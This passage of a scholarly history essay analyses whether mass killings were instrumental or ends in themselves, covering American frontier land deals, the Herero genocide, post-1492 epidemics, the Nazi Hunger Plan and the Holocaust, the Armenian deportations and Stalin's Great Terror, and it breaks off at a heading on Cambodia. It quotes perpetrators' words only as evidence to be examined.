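| The tribe thinks its own chance is 60% | 40 | 50 | Sale |
| The tribe thinks its own chance is 60%, and distant taxpayers pay the settlers' costs | 40 | 30 | War |
| Both sides think the settlers have a 90% chance, and distant taxpayers pay the settlers' costs | Nothing | 10 | The tribe leaves for little or no payment |

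In this example, greater strength lowers the price of the land until the stronger side can take it with a threat, but does not itself cause war. War breaks out in the third row because the two sides disagree about who would win and the settlers no longer pay for the fighting. The tribe makes the same mistake about its chances in the second row, but there the settlers would have to pay for a war, so they are willing to pay enough to avoid one.

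The legal scholar Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, accepts much of this but rejects the choice between raiding and trading, arguing that American officials combined purchase with bribery, bluff and threats because this was cheaper than either an honest market or open war. In 1824, for example, US negotiators bribed a Creek faction to give up land that the nation's leaders had refused to sell. The Creeks executed the faction's leader, but the signed treaty gave the Americans leverage, and the nation's leaders soon agreed to sell. Georgia's governor said in 1830 that treaties were "expedients" for getting land from "ignorant, intractable, and savage people" without bloodshed.

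Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo model this by letting settlers use violence before they make an offer, and find that settlers do so to pay less. In the first row of the table, if settlers burned the tribe's crops and so raised its cost of war from 20 to 30, the least the tribe would accept would fall from 10 to nothing. The violence would be worthwhile if it cost less than it saved on the price. *The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992), a thesis on actual treaties, concluded that the US government did use its military strength to reduce what it paid.

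There is good evidence that early American leaders thought about costs in this way. Kades quotes George Washington advising in 1783 that the only thing to gain from an Indian war was the soil, which "can be had by purchase at less expense". They had reason to be careful, because in King Philip's War, in the 1670s, Indians had damaged or destroyed more than half of Plymouth Colony's towns, and one in twelve of the colony's men had died in the fighting.

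Anderson and McChesney's own evidence is a comparison of treaties and battles. Treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, according to a newspaper column quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties ceased. Anderson and McChesney put much of this down to the replacement of local militias by a standing army. Settlers no longer had to fight for land themselves, and professional soldiers had careers to make. In a passage quoted in Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, they say such soldiers can benefit from a war that leaves the country as a whole worse off.

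The timing fits, but other things changed too. The frontier had reached the Plains, where some tribes had no leaders who could hold all their warriors to an agreement. Treaties are also a poor measure of peaceful trade, because many belong in the last row of the table. For example, the United States removed the Cherokees under a treaty that most of them rejected.

A later statistical study gives the army less importance. Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier (2022), in *European Recessions and Native American Conflict*, examined six western military districts from 1869 to 1890. In an average month, a district had a 21 per cent chance of a deadly conflict between the army and Native Americans. A large rise in immigration combined with access to railways (one standard deviation on their measure) raised that chance by about ten percentage points. The number of troops made little difference. To test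 whether immigration caused the conflict, they looked at immigration that followed British recessions, because those recessions had nothing to do with events on the frontier. But a British recession could also have affected the West through the American economy, so the causal claim is less secure than they suggest. The standing army also existed throughout their period, so they tested the effect of having more soldiers, not the effect of having a standing army.

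The Acadians, French settlers around the Bay of Fundy, are an exception to both Wolfe's argument and the general American pattern. They lived beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century with almost no violence, even though they farmed good land. No government was willing to fight for them, so they would have had to pay for a war themselves. They also farmed mostly tidal marshes that they had drained, which may have left less to fight over.

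### The Herero war

In German South West Africa, now Namibia, the army kept killing after people on its own side had pointed out what would be lost. The Herero, a cattle-herding people, rose against German rule in January 1904. General Lothar von Trotha tried to surround them at the Waterberg plateau in August, but most broke out and fled into the Omaheke desert. He put half his units along the desert's edge to shoot anyone who tried to return to land and water, according to Washington Monthly's *Heart of Dunkelheit* (2011).

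On 2 October he ordered that every Herero found inside German territory, armed or unarmed, be shot. He would no longer take in women and children, but would drive them back or have his men fire at them. In an accompanying instruction, he told the troops to fire over the heads of women and children to make them run, which in practice meant running back into the desert.

No one took a census before the war, and estimates of the dead range from about 24,000 to 100,000. Historians commonly put the Herero population at around 80,000 before the war and 15,000 or 16,000 afterwards. Berlin cancelled the order in December 1904. The army then held the survivors in camps and used them as forced labourers. By the army's own count, nearly half the prisoners died.

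The colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, had objected to destroying the Herero because the colony needed them as cattle breeders and workers. He wanted to negotiate, but Trotha refused. Trotha thus rejected a substitute for extermination, as well as a clear warning of the damage it would do. The order also covered people who were fleeing, unarmed and dying of thirst. All three tests count against a motive of land or labour, much more clearly than in California.

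They do not prove that Trotha wanted the deaths for their own sake. He told his superiors that the uprising was the start of a racial struggle and that Africans yielded only to force. He also said that sick women and children would infect his soldiers and use up their supplies. The invented ruler who feared an imaginary attack would have acted much the same way.

The historian Isabel Hull proposed a different explanation in *Absolute Destruction* (2005). According to Proveana's *Hull*, a catalogue entry for the book, she argued that the German army's routines, "unchecked by effective civilian institutions", led it to seek the complete destruction of its enemies. German officers learned that a war should end in one annihilating battle. When the battle at the Waterberg did not annihilate the Herero, a negotiated peace would have looked like defeat, so the officers pursued them into the desert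 and kept going. Troops were already killing captives before the October order, which on this view confirmed what the army was doing. In her account, the extermination did not require a plan from the start or a special ideology.

Hull's argument explains the escalation well. It also identifies a danger that the distinction between means and ends can miss, which is that an organisation can continue killing because its procedures define anything less as failure. But routine cannot be the whole explanation. Hull describes the army's aim as "perfect order and complete obedience by the enemy population" (quoted in Kleen, 2016), and the belief that only this counts as safety is close to what Leader Maynard calls security ideology. In addition, the same army killed about 6,500 Belgian and French civilians in 1914 but did not try to destroy either people. Racism probably made the difference, by making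 the destruction of a whole African people seem an acceptable way to finish a war.

### Epidemics after 1492

Far more people died in the Americas from European diseases than from weapons. Smallpox, measles and other infections had circulated in Europe for centuries, so most Europeans who survived childhood had some immunity, while people in the Americas had none. Kades cites estimates that first outbreaks rarely killed less than 80 or 90 per cent of those they reached, and that New England's Indian population fell from 70,000 in 1600 to under 12,000 by 1675. Estimates of the hemisphere's population in 1492 range from under 10 million to over 100 million, so the total number of deaths is very uncertain.

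The epidemics that followed European colonisation are the main historical example of incidental death on a huge scale. Colonists did not understand infection well enough to control it, and the diseases often reached peoples who had never seen a European. Many colonists were glad of the result. The Puritan minister Increase Mather wrote that when Indians quarrelled with colonists over land, "God ended the Controversy by sending the Small-pox". People can welcome deaths they did not intend, but those who benefit from a side effect have little reason to prevent it.

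Kades goes further and argues that land laws helped buyers of tribal land benefit from disease. By encouraging dense settlement, the laws brought infection closer to the tribes and drove away the game they hunted. This made the land worth less to the tribes, so they sold it more cheaply. Kades shows that the laws had this effect, but that is weaker evidence that legislators wanted it.

There was at least one deliberate attempt to spread smallpox. In June 1763, William Trent, a trader at Fort Pitt, recorded in his journal that the fort's defenders had given visiting Delaware envoys two blankets and a handkerchief from the smallpox hospital. He hoped they would "have the desired effect". Smallpox was already in the region, so it is unclear whether the gift infected anyone. Kades nevertheless says that no evidence shows the British acted on General Amherst's proposal, made the same year, to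 infect hostile tribes.

Conquest made the epidemics much deadlier than infection alone would have been. War and forced labour left people hungry and crowded together, with nobody to nurse the sick or plant crops. On Hispaniola, where the Spanish first settled, the native population was probably in the hundreds of thousands in 1492, but the Spanish counted only about 26,000 in 1514, four years before the first recorded smallpox epidemic there. Earlier infections may have caused some of this decline, but forced labour in the gold mines, hunger and violence clearly killed a great many people. The Spanish wanted the native people as workers, but as in the Congo, this did little to protect them from men who hoped to get rich quickly and leave.

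By the nineteenth century, governments could prevent some of these deaths. In 1832 the US Congress paid for smallpox vaccinations for Indians, which protected nearby settlers and made it easier to move tribes west. The Secretary of War decided not to send doctors as far up the Missouri River as the Mandan. Smallpox reached the Mandan in 1837 and killed most of them.

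## Records of Nazi Germany: starvation for food and the extermination of the Jews

The Mongols, Leopold's officials and the settlers of California lived in such different conditions that it is hard to tell how much of the killing their motives explain. Nazi Germany allows a closer comparison because in 1941 the same leaders planned to starve much of the Soviet population to take its food and began to exterminate the Jews, during the same war and partly in the same places. Germany later ran short of workers, so we can compare how each group fared once its labour became more valuable.

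In *The Extermination of the European Jews*, the historian Christian Gerlach estimates that Germany and its allies killed 6 million Jews and between 6 and 8 million other non-combatants. The second figure includes 3 million Soviet prisoners of war, about a million victims of anti-guerrilla operations and another million who died in famines that German policies caused. Germany killed about 95 per cent of its non-combatant victims after it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941.

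### The Hunger Plan

Germany could not feed itself, and by 1940 a blockade was cutting off grain from overseas. Nazi leaders believed that hunger under the earlier British blockade had helped cause Germany's defeat in 1918. Herbert Backe, the second-ranking official in the food ministry, proposed taking grain from the Soviet Union instead. *The Purpose of the Russian Campaign Is the Decimation* (2013) traces how his idea, which historians call the Hunger Plan, became state policy in the six months before the invasion.

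The Soviet Union no longer had much grain to spare, because its population had grown by about 30 million since before the First World War and far more people lived in cities. In a directive of 23 May 1941, German agricultural officials calculated that exports could return almost to their old level if the average person consumed 220 kilograms of grain a year instead of 250 and horses also ate less. Cutting consumption by 30 kilograms each for 170 million people would save about 5 million tonnes a year.

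If everyone had eaten 12 per cent less, most people would have survived. But the officials did not think they could enforce such a cut, because people in other occupied countries evaded food controls through the black market. They noticed that the fertile "black soil" region in the south was separate from the forests and industrial cities of the north, which consumed more food than they grew. Germany could therefore take the southern surplus by cutting off the north, including Moscow and Leningrad.

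American prosecutors read parts of this directive aloud at Nuremberg. According to the transcript published by PHDN, a French history website, the officials predicted that tens of millions of people "will become redundant and will either die or have to emigrate to Siberia". The officials ruled out sending southern grain to save these people, because that would weaken Germany against the blockade. They also ruled out rationing, which would have given the inhabitants a claim to be fed. But they exempted the oil district of the Caucasus, which would keep receiving food although it could not feed itself.

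Three weeks earlier, on 2 May, Backe had discussed the idea with other senior officials. The minutes, in Harvard Law School Library's *Memorandum on the economic consequences of the invasion of the Soviet Union*, record that Germany could continue the war only by feeding all its armed forces from Russia, and that "many millions" would starve as a result. The historian Alex Kay thinks the meeting was as important as the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. He reads the minutes as evidence of broad agreement to mass murder.

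Arnold and Lübbers (2007), in *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht*, dispute this, arguing that fewer people attended than Kay supposes and that the minutes record Backe's demand rather than a joint decision. General Georg Thomas, who had called the meeting, wanted to keep Soviet farms and factories producing, and Hitler never signed the draft order on how to exploit the territory. These are good reasons for doubting that everyone in the room agreed, but Arnold and Lübbers also think Backe could only have made such a demand on Hitler's instructions. In November 1941 Hermann Göring, who was in charge of the economic exploitation, told Italy's foreign minister that 20 to 30 million people would starve in Russia within the year. The historian Peter Longerich quoted the remark in an expert report for the British libel case *Irving v Penguin Books & Lipstadt* (Irving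 Trial Archive).

The plan's motive was largely instrumental. The planners wanted grain, and they were willing to feed people whose work they needed. It is less clear whether they intended the deaths as a means or only foresaw them. They needed the northern cities to stop consuming southern grain, and might have said they did not care whether the inhabitants died or left. But they noted that the railways could not take people to Siberia, so they knew that most would have nowhere to go.

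Some Nazi leaders wanted to reduce the Slavic population as well as seize grain. The directive describes the Great Russians as a permanent enemy of Germany and Europe, whoever governed them. The SS general Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski testified at Nuremberg that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had spoken before the invasion of reducing the Slavic population by 30 million. Bach-Zelewski had reason to blame Himmler, who was dead by then, but SS planners did want to settle Germans on much of the land and remove most of the people living there, which the famine would have helped them do.

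The Germans starved far fewer people than Backe had expected, mainly because the army could not carry out the plan. It never had enough troops to seal off whole regions, and city dwellers went to the countryside to barter for food. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a collection on war and civilians, adds that some soldiers pitied starving people and gave food back to them. The Germans did besiege Leningrad, where up to a million people died, and they deliberately kept food from Kyiv and Kharkiv. The historian Timothy Snyder estimates that they starved 4.2 million Soviet citizens in all, including prisoners of war.

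### Soviet prisoners of war

Prisoners were easier to starve than cities because they could not leave to look for food. The German army captured about 5.7 million Soviet soldiers during the war, and about 2 million of them had died by February 1942. The army had captured roughly 2 million men in France in 1940, and very few of them died.

By the autumn of 1941 the war was clearly not going to end quickly, and German industry needed to replace the men at the front. On 31 October Hitler ordered the large-scale use of Soviet prisoners as workers. A week later Göring told officials that Hitler's view on using them had changed fundamentally. This change created a natural substitution test, because the prisoners were now worth more to the regime alive.

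At first little changed. In mid-November the army's quartermaster-general, Eduard Wagner, said that prisoners who were not working would have to starve. In February 1942 the labour official Werner Mansfeld complained that 3.9 million Russians had been available and only 1.1 million were left. He said that half a million had died since November and that Germany would not have been so short of workers if it had decided to use the Russians in time.

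Deaths then fell sharply, from about 270,000 prisoners a month up to February 1942 to an average of roughly 30,000 a month between then and the end of the war. This was partly because the camps held fewer people, the weakest had already died, and the winter's typhus epidemics had passed. But the regime also improved rations, and its officials said they did so to get workers. This suggests an instrumental motive mixed with great indifference. Contempt for the prisoners probably explains why the change came so late, even though Germany had needed their labor for months.

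Jewish prisoners did not benefit in the same way. SS units searched the camps for Jews and commissars, the Communist Party's political officers in the Red Army, and shot them. In May 1942 Hitler suspended the order to shoot commissars, partly because it discouraged Soviet troops from surrendering. The killing of Jewish prisoners continued, and very few survived. Yet Gerlach points out that most Jews in the camps for British, American, French and Yugoslav prisoners survived unharmed. Germany had reason to fear reprisals against its own soldiers in British and American hands, so even its treatment of Jews could depend on what Germany stood to lose.

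### Jewish labour and the decision to kill

Before the war, the regime mainly wanted Jews to leave, and robbed them as they went. It drove about half the Jews of Germany, Austria and the Czech lands into exile. After conquering Poland, it considered deporting Europe's Jews to the Lublin region, Madagascar and later Siberia. Many would have died there, but at this stage the regime still let some Jews emigrate.

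The regime closed most of the remaining routes out in October 1941, when Himmler banned Jewish emigration. In *The Origins of the Final Solution* (2004), the historian Christopher Browning describes a Spanish proposal that month to move about 2,000 Jews with Spanish nationality from France to Spanish Morocco. Reinhard Heydrich, Himmler's deputy who ran the security police, objected partly because they would then be out of reach of the measures he planned to take after the war. The invented ruler who wanted a people gone would have accepted this offer, so the refusal is strong evidence that Heydrich no longer wanted only to have the Jews gone.

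Heydrich also complained in early October that demands for Jewish workers would prevent a "total resettlement" of the Jews from occupied territory, according to Holocaust Controversies (2018), a blog by researchers who rebut Holocaust denial. Someone who wanted Jews mainly for their work would have seen those demands as a reason to keep them.

The clearest conflict was in the occupied Baltic states and Belarus, under the Nazi administrator Hinrich Lohse. In November 1941 he asked Berlin whether he should have all Jews killed regardless of age, sex and economic needs, such as the army's demand for skilled workers. The army then complained that the killings had deprived its workshops of Jewish craftsmen it could not replace. In early December, Lohse told the police chiefs to stop killing such workers, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Lohse Orders Halt to Killing of Jewish Skilled Workers*.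 The protection was temporary, because he also wanted local people trained to replace them. On 18 December the ministry in Berlin answered that "economic considerations are not to be taken into account", in Yad Vashem's translation.

The ministry added the words "in principle", and officials continued to make exceptions. Karl Jäger, who commanded a killing unit in Lithuania, reported on 1 December that it had killed about 137,000 people, nearly all of them Jews. He had wanted to kill the remaining Jewish workers and their families, but the army and the civil administration had stopped him. About 34,500 Jews were still alive in three ghettos. Officials spared them for a time on economic grounds, despite opposition from people who aimed to kill all the Jews.

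Yad Vashem's *From a Wehrmacht Report on the Extermination of the Jews*, an army armaments report sent to General Thomas on 2 December 1941, shows that officials knew the killing had disadvantages for Germany. The report lists fewer mouths to feed and fewer enemies among the advantages of the shootings in Ukraine. It lists the loss of craftsmen whom even the army needed, and the effects on the German troops and police, as disadvantages. It also asks who would produce anything there if the Germans shot the Jews, let the prisoners die and starved the cities.

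In September 1942 General Curt von Gienanth, the army's commander in central Poland, gave similar figures for industry there. Of a little over a million workers, 300,000 were Jews, and about 100,000 of those were skilled. He asked for time to replace them. Himmler agreed to keep some Jewish armaments workers in camps, but said that they too would one day have to disappear, as Hitler wished. Gienanth lost his post. This case passes the damage test better than anything in the records of conquest, because Himmler knew that killing the workers would harm industry, accepted part of Gienanth's argument as a reason for delay, and still intended to kill them all.

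### Jews kept alive for work

The regime did use hundreds of thousands of Jews as workers. The ghetto at Łódź produced goods for the army until the summer of 1944. At Auschwitz, SS doctors selected some new arrivals for labour and sent the rest to the gas chambers. In December 1942 Hitler allowed Himmler to release individual Jews in return for large sums of foreign currency. The leaders would therefore sometimes accept labour or money in place of a Jewish death, which does not fit a purely terminal motive that overrode everything else.

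But labour often postponed death or caused it. According to the minutes of the Wannsee conference, Heydrich expected hard labour to kill many Jews and said that the Germans would have to deal "accordingly" with the survivors, who would be strong enough to rebuild Jewish life. On 3 and 4 November 1943, the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jews in camps around Lublin, most of them workers. Himmler feared more uprisings after recent prisoner revolts at the Treblinka and Sobibor death camps. This was a practical reason for the shootings, but the prisoners were dangerous largely because they knew that the Germans meant to kill them.

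The deportations from Hungary in 1944 combined the two aims. Germany had already deported nearly all its own Jews, but it needed labour so badly that Hitler agreed to bring in 100,000 Hungarian Jews to build underground aircraft factories. Between May and July, Hungarian police and German officials deported about 437,000 people, most of them to Auschwitz. The SS selected perhaps a quarter for work and killed most of the others on arrival. The need for labour explains why some survived the selection, but not why the Germans took children and old people to Auschwitz, since Hungary was already conscripting Jewish men for labour without their families.

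The reach test also suggests a motive beyond labour, land or food. Heydrich's list at Wannsee included Jews in countries Germany did not control, among them 4,000 in Ireland. In July 1944, with the army retreating, the Germans shipped more than 1,700 Jews from Rhodes and Kos to the Greek mainland and sent them on by train to Auschwitz. The Germans robbed them, but did not need to deport them to do so.

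### Did the trains harm the war effort?

Many people cite the deportation trains as proof that the Nazis put killing Jews before winning the war. A review in the London Review of Books, for example, describes "militarily priceless" railway carriages carrying Jews across central Europe in 1944. If the deportations had used such carriages on a large scale, that would be very strong evidence from the damage test.

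The deportations used little of the railways' capacity, however. About 147 trains carried the Jews of Hungary to their deaths over eight weeks, fewer than three a day, with about 3,000 people packed into each. The German railways ran about 20,000 trains a day. Even if each deportation train also returned empty, these journeys made up well under 0.1 per cent of the traffic. The historian Peter Hayes makes a similar argument in *Why?* (2017) about the deportations as a whole, which needed about 2,000 trains over several years.

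The army also had priority when trains were scarce. In the summer of 1942 the railways suspended deportations within occupied Poland for about two weeks because of the offensive in the Soviet Union. They did so again that winter, and in January 1943 Himmler had to ask the transport ministry for more trains. The deportations may have delayed trains on particular lines, but there is little evidence that they did serious military harm. The loss of workers did much more damage.

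### Himmler on killing children

In a speech to party leaders at Posen on 6 October 1943, Himmler gave a reason for killing Jewish children. He said he had not felt entitled to kill the men and let their children grow up to take revenge on the Germans' children and grandchildren. Taken literally, this is an instrumental motive, since he wanted the children dead to prevent a future danger. But the danger he described came from killing the men, so it cannot explain why the killing began.

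He also wanted his listeners to share responsibility. He told them he was explaining a hard decision, and claiming it was necessary made it sound more respectable. But he was not addressing the public or a court, and he openly admitted to the killing, so he had less reason than most perpetrators to invent an excuse and may well have believed what he said.

### The historians' dispute

From the 1970s, historians argued over whether Hitler had long planned the extermination. "Intentionalists" such as Lucy Dawidowicz thought he had wanted it since the 1920s and waited for an opportunity. "Functionalists" such as Hans Mommsen and Martin Broszat thought it grew out of rivalry between agencies, failed deportation plans and local officials' attempts to solve problems that Nazi policy had created. This dispute over how the regime reached its decision doesn't settle whether the motive was instrumental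 or terminal, because a leader can gradually come to want deaths for their own sake or spend years planning an instrumental killing.

The historians Götz Aly and Susanne Heim made the boldest case for an economic motive in *Architects of Annihilation*, first published in German in 1991. They studied young economists and population experts who thought Poland had too many small traders and too many people for its farms. These planners proposed removing the Jews so that Poles could take over their trades and the economy would become more productive. Aly and Heim showed that educated experts supplied utilitarian reasons for removing whole populations. Their critics replied that these experts did not make the decision to kill. Overcrowding in rural Poland also does not explain why Germany deported Jews from Amsterdam and Paris.

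Gerlach argues that food and labour mattered more as the war went on, and that food policy contributed to the murder of Jews in Poland and elsewhere. The killing of Jews peaked in 1942, when Germany was bringing in so many Soviet and Polish workers that it could do without Jewish ones. Germany was also short of food, and that summer Backe pressed for the removal of Poland's Jews. Browning, quoted on the publisher's page for Gerlach's book, says Gerlach makes a strong case that the relationship between the persecution and concerns about labour, food, housing and transport changed.

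Saving food can have been only a small part of the reason for exterminating the Jews. The official ration in Polish ghettos in 1941 was about 184 calories a day, or roughly 55 grams of grain. At that rate, two million people would have consumed about 40,000 tonnes a year, whereas the planners hoped to take millions of tonnes from the Soviet Union. The true saving was larger, because Jews bought much more food on the black market and would all have died sooner without it. But in the Soviet Union, officials had already starved people to get food without trying to find and kill every one of them.

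In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), the economic historian Adam Tooze explains the killing by both these pressures and ideology. He argues that killing Jews wasted labour, but that the regime could reconcile this with its economic needs because it left more food for the workers it kept. He also stresses that Hitler saw the United States as the centre of a Jewish conspiracy against Germany. On this account, economic reasoning helped officials carry out the extermination and made it seem less wasteful, but Hitler's beliefs about the Jews were still essential.

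Snyder puts land at the centre of Hitler's thinking in *Black Earth* (2015). He argues that Hitler saw history as a struggle between races for territory and thought the Jews had corrupted that struggle with ideas of law and mercy. He also argues that Jews were in most danger where Germany or the Soviet Union had destroyed the state, leaving nobody to protect them as citizens. State destruction explains where the killers succeeded better than it explains what they wanted. The Germans and local collaborators killed nearly all the Jews who remained in Estonia, while nearly all of Denmark's survived. But a surviving state could also help the killers, as Hungary did in 1944. Romania organised the deaths of at least 250,000 Jews and then refused to hand over another 250,000.

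Saul Friedländer's *Nazi Germany and the Jews* (1997 and 2007) treats ideology as the main motive. He uses the term "redemptive antisemitism" for Hitler's belief that Germany and the Aryan world could be saved only by getting rid of the Jews. This belief explains why the killing extended across Europe better than food or land does, but it explains the timing less well, because Hitler held it for years before he had Jews killed on this scale. Most historians reject Goldhagen's much broader claim about ordinary Germans.

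Most historians now take positions between the two original camps. They generally agree that Hitler's hatred of Jews and his approval were indispensable, that he had no detailed plan of extermination before the war, and that initiatives from below helped to radicalise policy during 1941. They still disagree about when he decided to kill all of Europe's Jews. Browning puts the main decisions in the summer and autumn of 1941, and Gerlach puts the decisive one in December. Historians also widely accept that economic needs affected when and where Jews died and who survived for a time, but few think these needs alone explain the attempt to kill all of them.

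### Self-defence within a delusion

On all three tests, the murder of the Jews looks much more like an end in itself than the Hunger Plan does. But the frightened ruler in the invented case would have produced the same test results, and Nazi leaders constantly spoke as if they were frightened. In January 1939 Hitler predicted that if "international Jewish financiers" started another world war, it would end in the annihilation of Europe's Jews. After a meeting with Hitler, Himmler wrote in his diary for 18 December 1941, beside "Jewish question", that the Jews should be exterminated "as partisans". Historians disagree about whether he was recording Hitler's words or his own proposal.

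Two days earlier Hans Frank, who governed central Poland, had told his officials that the war would be "only a partial success" if Europe's Jews survived it while Germans had shed their best blood to save Europe, according to the transcript on PHDN. He also complained about how much the Jews ate. The speech thus combines an imaginary war of defence, a wish for the Jews to disappear and an ordinary concern about food.

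Levene (2000), in *Why Is the Twentieth Century the Century of Genocide?*, describes how states blame a population they see as hostile for forcing them into a "war of self-defense" that they must fight without mercy. Nazi leaders spoke about the Jews in this way. If they believed what they said, as Leader Maynard thinks, the extermination was to them a means of self-defense against a threat that did not exist.

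It is hard to say what could have persuaded the Nazis that Jews were not a threat. Hitler regarded both Soviet communism and American capitalism as Jewish, so he could take hostility from either as confirmation. Tens of thousands of German Jews had fought for Germany in the First World War, and in 1933 the regime exempted many of these veterans from its first ban on Jews in the civil service. It withdrew the exemption two years later and eventually deported veterans along with other Jews. Some Nazis may have feared what Jews would do, while others regarded the very existence of Jews as harmful. The surviving records are not enough to reliably tell these beliefs apart, even in Hitler's case.

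## Records of killings justified as self-defence: Armenians, Soviet citizens, Cambodians and Tutsi

The Nazi fear of the Jews had almost nothing to do with any danger they posed. In four other cases, leaders who called mass killing self-defence had real enemies. The Ottoman Empire was fighting Russia in 1915, Stalin expected war with Germany and Japan, the Khmer Rouge had a hostile neighbour in Vietnam, and Rwanda's government faced a rebel army. We can therefore compare the danger with the response and judge how far fear explains the killing.

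### The Ottoman Armenians

In the winter of 1914–15 Russia defeated an Ottoman army in the Caucasus, and tens of thousands of Ottoman soldiers died, many of them from cold. Ottoman leaders blamed the defeat on the Armenians, a Christian minority living on both sides of the border. From the spring of 1915 the government deported most of its Armenian subjects towards the Syrian desert. Soldiers, gendarmes and irregular bands killed many of the men early on, and many women and children died on the marches.

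Estimates of the Armenian dead range from about 300,000 in some Turkish accounts to 1.5 million. Henry Morgenthau, the American ambassador at the time, wrote of nearly a million in *Ambassador Morgenthau's Story*, close to what many historians now think. The Turkish historian Sonyel, in *Armenian Deportations*, calls a claim of two million a distortion.

*Who Ordered Armenian Massacres*, published by Genocide Diary, reprints part of Ambassador Morgenthau's account, in which Talaat, the interior minister, gave him three reasons for the policy: the Armenians had grown rich at the Turks' expense, wanted a separate state, and had helped the Russians. The first reason is a grievance about money, not security. Talaat also asked for a list of Armenians who held American life insurance, because they and their heirs were dead and the state could claim the payments. He defended the failure to separate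 innocent Armenians from guilty ones by saying that the innocent "might be guilty tomorrow".

Morgenthau published his account for American readers during the war and took care to point out how much the Turkish leaders sounded like German generals. His quotations may not be exact, but a similar reason appears in Ottoman documents. *Realities Behind the Relocation*, a Turkish parliamentary publication, quotes an official telegram in which the stated aim is to prevent Armenians from opposing the government and founding their own state. The same telegram rules out annihilation and instructs officials to feed the deportees. Defenders of the policy, whose case *Armenian Question and the Wartime Fate of the Armenians* summarises, conclude that most of the deaths came from hardship and poor administration, which would make them incidental.

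The killings at the end of the marches count heavily against this. The Armenian National Institute's *Henry Morgenthau, U.S. Ambassador to the Ottoman Empire (1913-16)* records his belief that the government had never meant to resettle the deportees, since the desert could not support them. In 1916 Ottoman forces and local irregulars killed probably more than 100,000 survivors around Deir ez-Zor in Syria. The victims were already far from the Russian front and mostly too weak to threaten anybody.

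The Ottoman government had faced some real danger. Several thousand Armenians, most of them Russian subjects, fought in volunteer units on the Russian side. In April 1915, after massacres nearby, Armenians in the city of Van took up arms and held out until Russian troops arrived. Many more Armenians had been serving in the Ottoman army, which disarmed them and later killed most of them. The government also deported Armenians from Ankara, hundreds of kilometres from the Russian front.

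The policy deprived the empire of farmers and craftsmen in the middle of a war. In 1916 the authorities removed thousands of Armenians who were building the Baghdad railway, a supply line for Ottoman armies, although the German engineers protested. Yet they did not deport most of Constantinople's Armenians, and Muslim households absorbed tens of thousands of Armenian women and children, usually by force. The leaders seem to have wanted the Armenians to stop existing as a people in Anatolia, which did not require killing every Armenian. Fear of Russia explains why they acted in 1915 and why they began near the front. It can explain what happened in Ankara and Deir ez-Zor only if they thought that any surviving community would one day be dangerous, and Talaat's remarks suggest that they did.

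### The Great Terror

Stalin's terror of 1937–38 destroyed much of the Soviet elite, but most of its victims were ordinary people. On 30 July 1937 Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the political police (the NKVD), issued *Mass Repressions* (Ezhov 1937), which ordered an operation against criminals, former kulaks and other "anti-Soviet elements". Kulaks were peasants whom the state had classed as rich, and it had deported many of them when it collectivised farming. Ezhov claimed these groups were behind most of the sabotage on farms, on railways and in factories. He told his officers to shoot the most hostile and send the others to camps or prisons for eight to ten years.

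He gave each region a quota. The first quotas totalled 268,950 arrests, including 75,950 executions, according to the Hoover Institution's *The Great Terror*, a study based on Soviet archives. Regional officials could ask for more, and Moscow encouraged them to. Omsk province started with a quota of 1,000 executions, and by 10 December its officials had condemned 11,050 people to death. The Bukovsky Archive's *1937 to 1952* lists similar requests from Armenia and the Gorky region. The operation was planned to last four months, but it went on for more than a year and produced 386,798 death sentences.

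The NKVD ran parallel operations against Poles, Germans, Latvians, Finns and others whom it suspected of links with foreign states. These added 247,157 death sentences. Whitewood (2015), in *The Purge of the Red Army and the Soviet Mass Operations, 1937–38*, puts executions in all the mass operations at about 683,000. Khlevniuk (2015), in *Top Down vs. Bottom-up*, counts 740,000 death sentences of every kind between October 1936 and November 1938.

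Germany and Japan were real enemies of the Soviet Union, but the internal conspiracy was imaginary. In *The Great Fear* (Oxford University Press), the historian James Harris finds almost all the charges baseless. Many of the victims could hardly have helped an invader. Ezhov's order set a quota of 10,000 executions for prisoners already in NKVD camps. When a regional chief asked what to do with prisoners over seventy, Ezhov told him to shoot them.

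Historians disagree about why Stalin ordered the killings. Khlevniuk and others think he wanted to destroy a potential "fifth column", people who would help an enemy from within during a war. The phrase came from the Spanish Civil War, which Stalin followed closely. In June 1937 he told military leaders that the supposed plotters in the Red Army wanted "a second Spain". Arch Getty instead argues that regional party bosses feared losing the elections planned for 1937 and pressed Stalin to remove their opponents.

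Getty's explanation doesn't account well for the national operations, since regional bosses had no special reason to fear Poles or Latvians in elections. Khlevniuk also notes that 24 of the 58 leading regional secretaries had already lost their posts by July 1937, and most of these men were soon dead, so they were in no position to dictate to Stalin. The pattern of sentences fits the fifth-column explanation better. The NKVD condemned to death about half of those it sentenced in the operation against kulaks and criminals, but nearly three-quarters of those in the national operations. This evidence is only suggestive, because the national operations had no quotas, which left local officers freer to choose execution.

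Whitewood thinks the war explanation doesn't explain well why the killing began when it did, because the Soviet Union faced no immediate attack in July 1937 and Japan was about to become tied down in China. He suggests that the "discovery" of a plot in the Red Army that May and June shocked Stalin into acting against groups he already distrusted. Whitewood admits that important documents remain classified and that any account involves some speculation.

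Others give more weight to Stalin's character and his wish for power. The Quarterly Review's *Whitewashing the Great Terror* defends the historian Robert Conquest's view that Stalin's paranoia produced the terror. But paranoia would explain why Stalin believed in the threat, so it is not an alternative to that belief. The wish for personal power explains the killing of rivals better than it explains the killing of horse thieves and Polish railway workers. Vyacheslav Molotov, who headed the government under Stalin, later said that the army commanders had to go even though they were not spies, because in a war they might have become a fifth column or challenged Stalin's authority. Stalin probably did not distinguish sharply between a danger to himself and a danger to the state.

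Marxist ideology influenced whom Stalin feared. The NKVD worked largely from existing files on former kulaks, priests, tsarist officers and members of banned parties, whom Bolsheviks expected to be enemies because of their class or past. But an ideological wish to remake society does not explain why the police also hunted former prisoners of war from Poland and people who had worked for German firms. Fear of a wartime fifth column accounts for more of the killing than any other explanation, though it would not have been directed at so many people without Bolshevik ideas about natural enemies.

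The regime badly damaged itself by removing about 35,000 officers from the army and killing so many party and state officials that, in Harris's account, the country was in danger of becoming ungovernable.

### Khmer Rouge Cambodia

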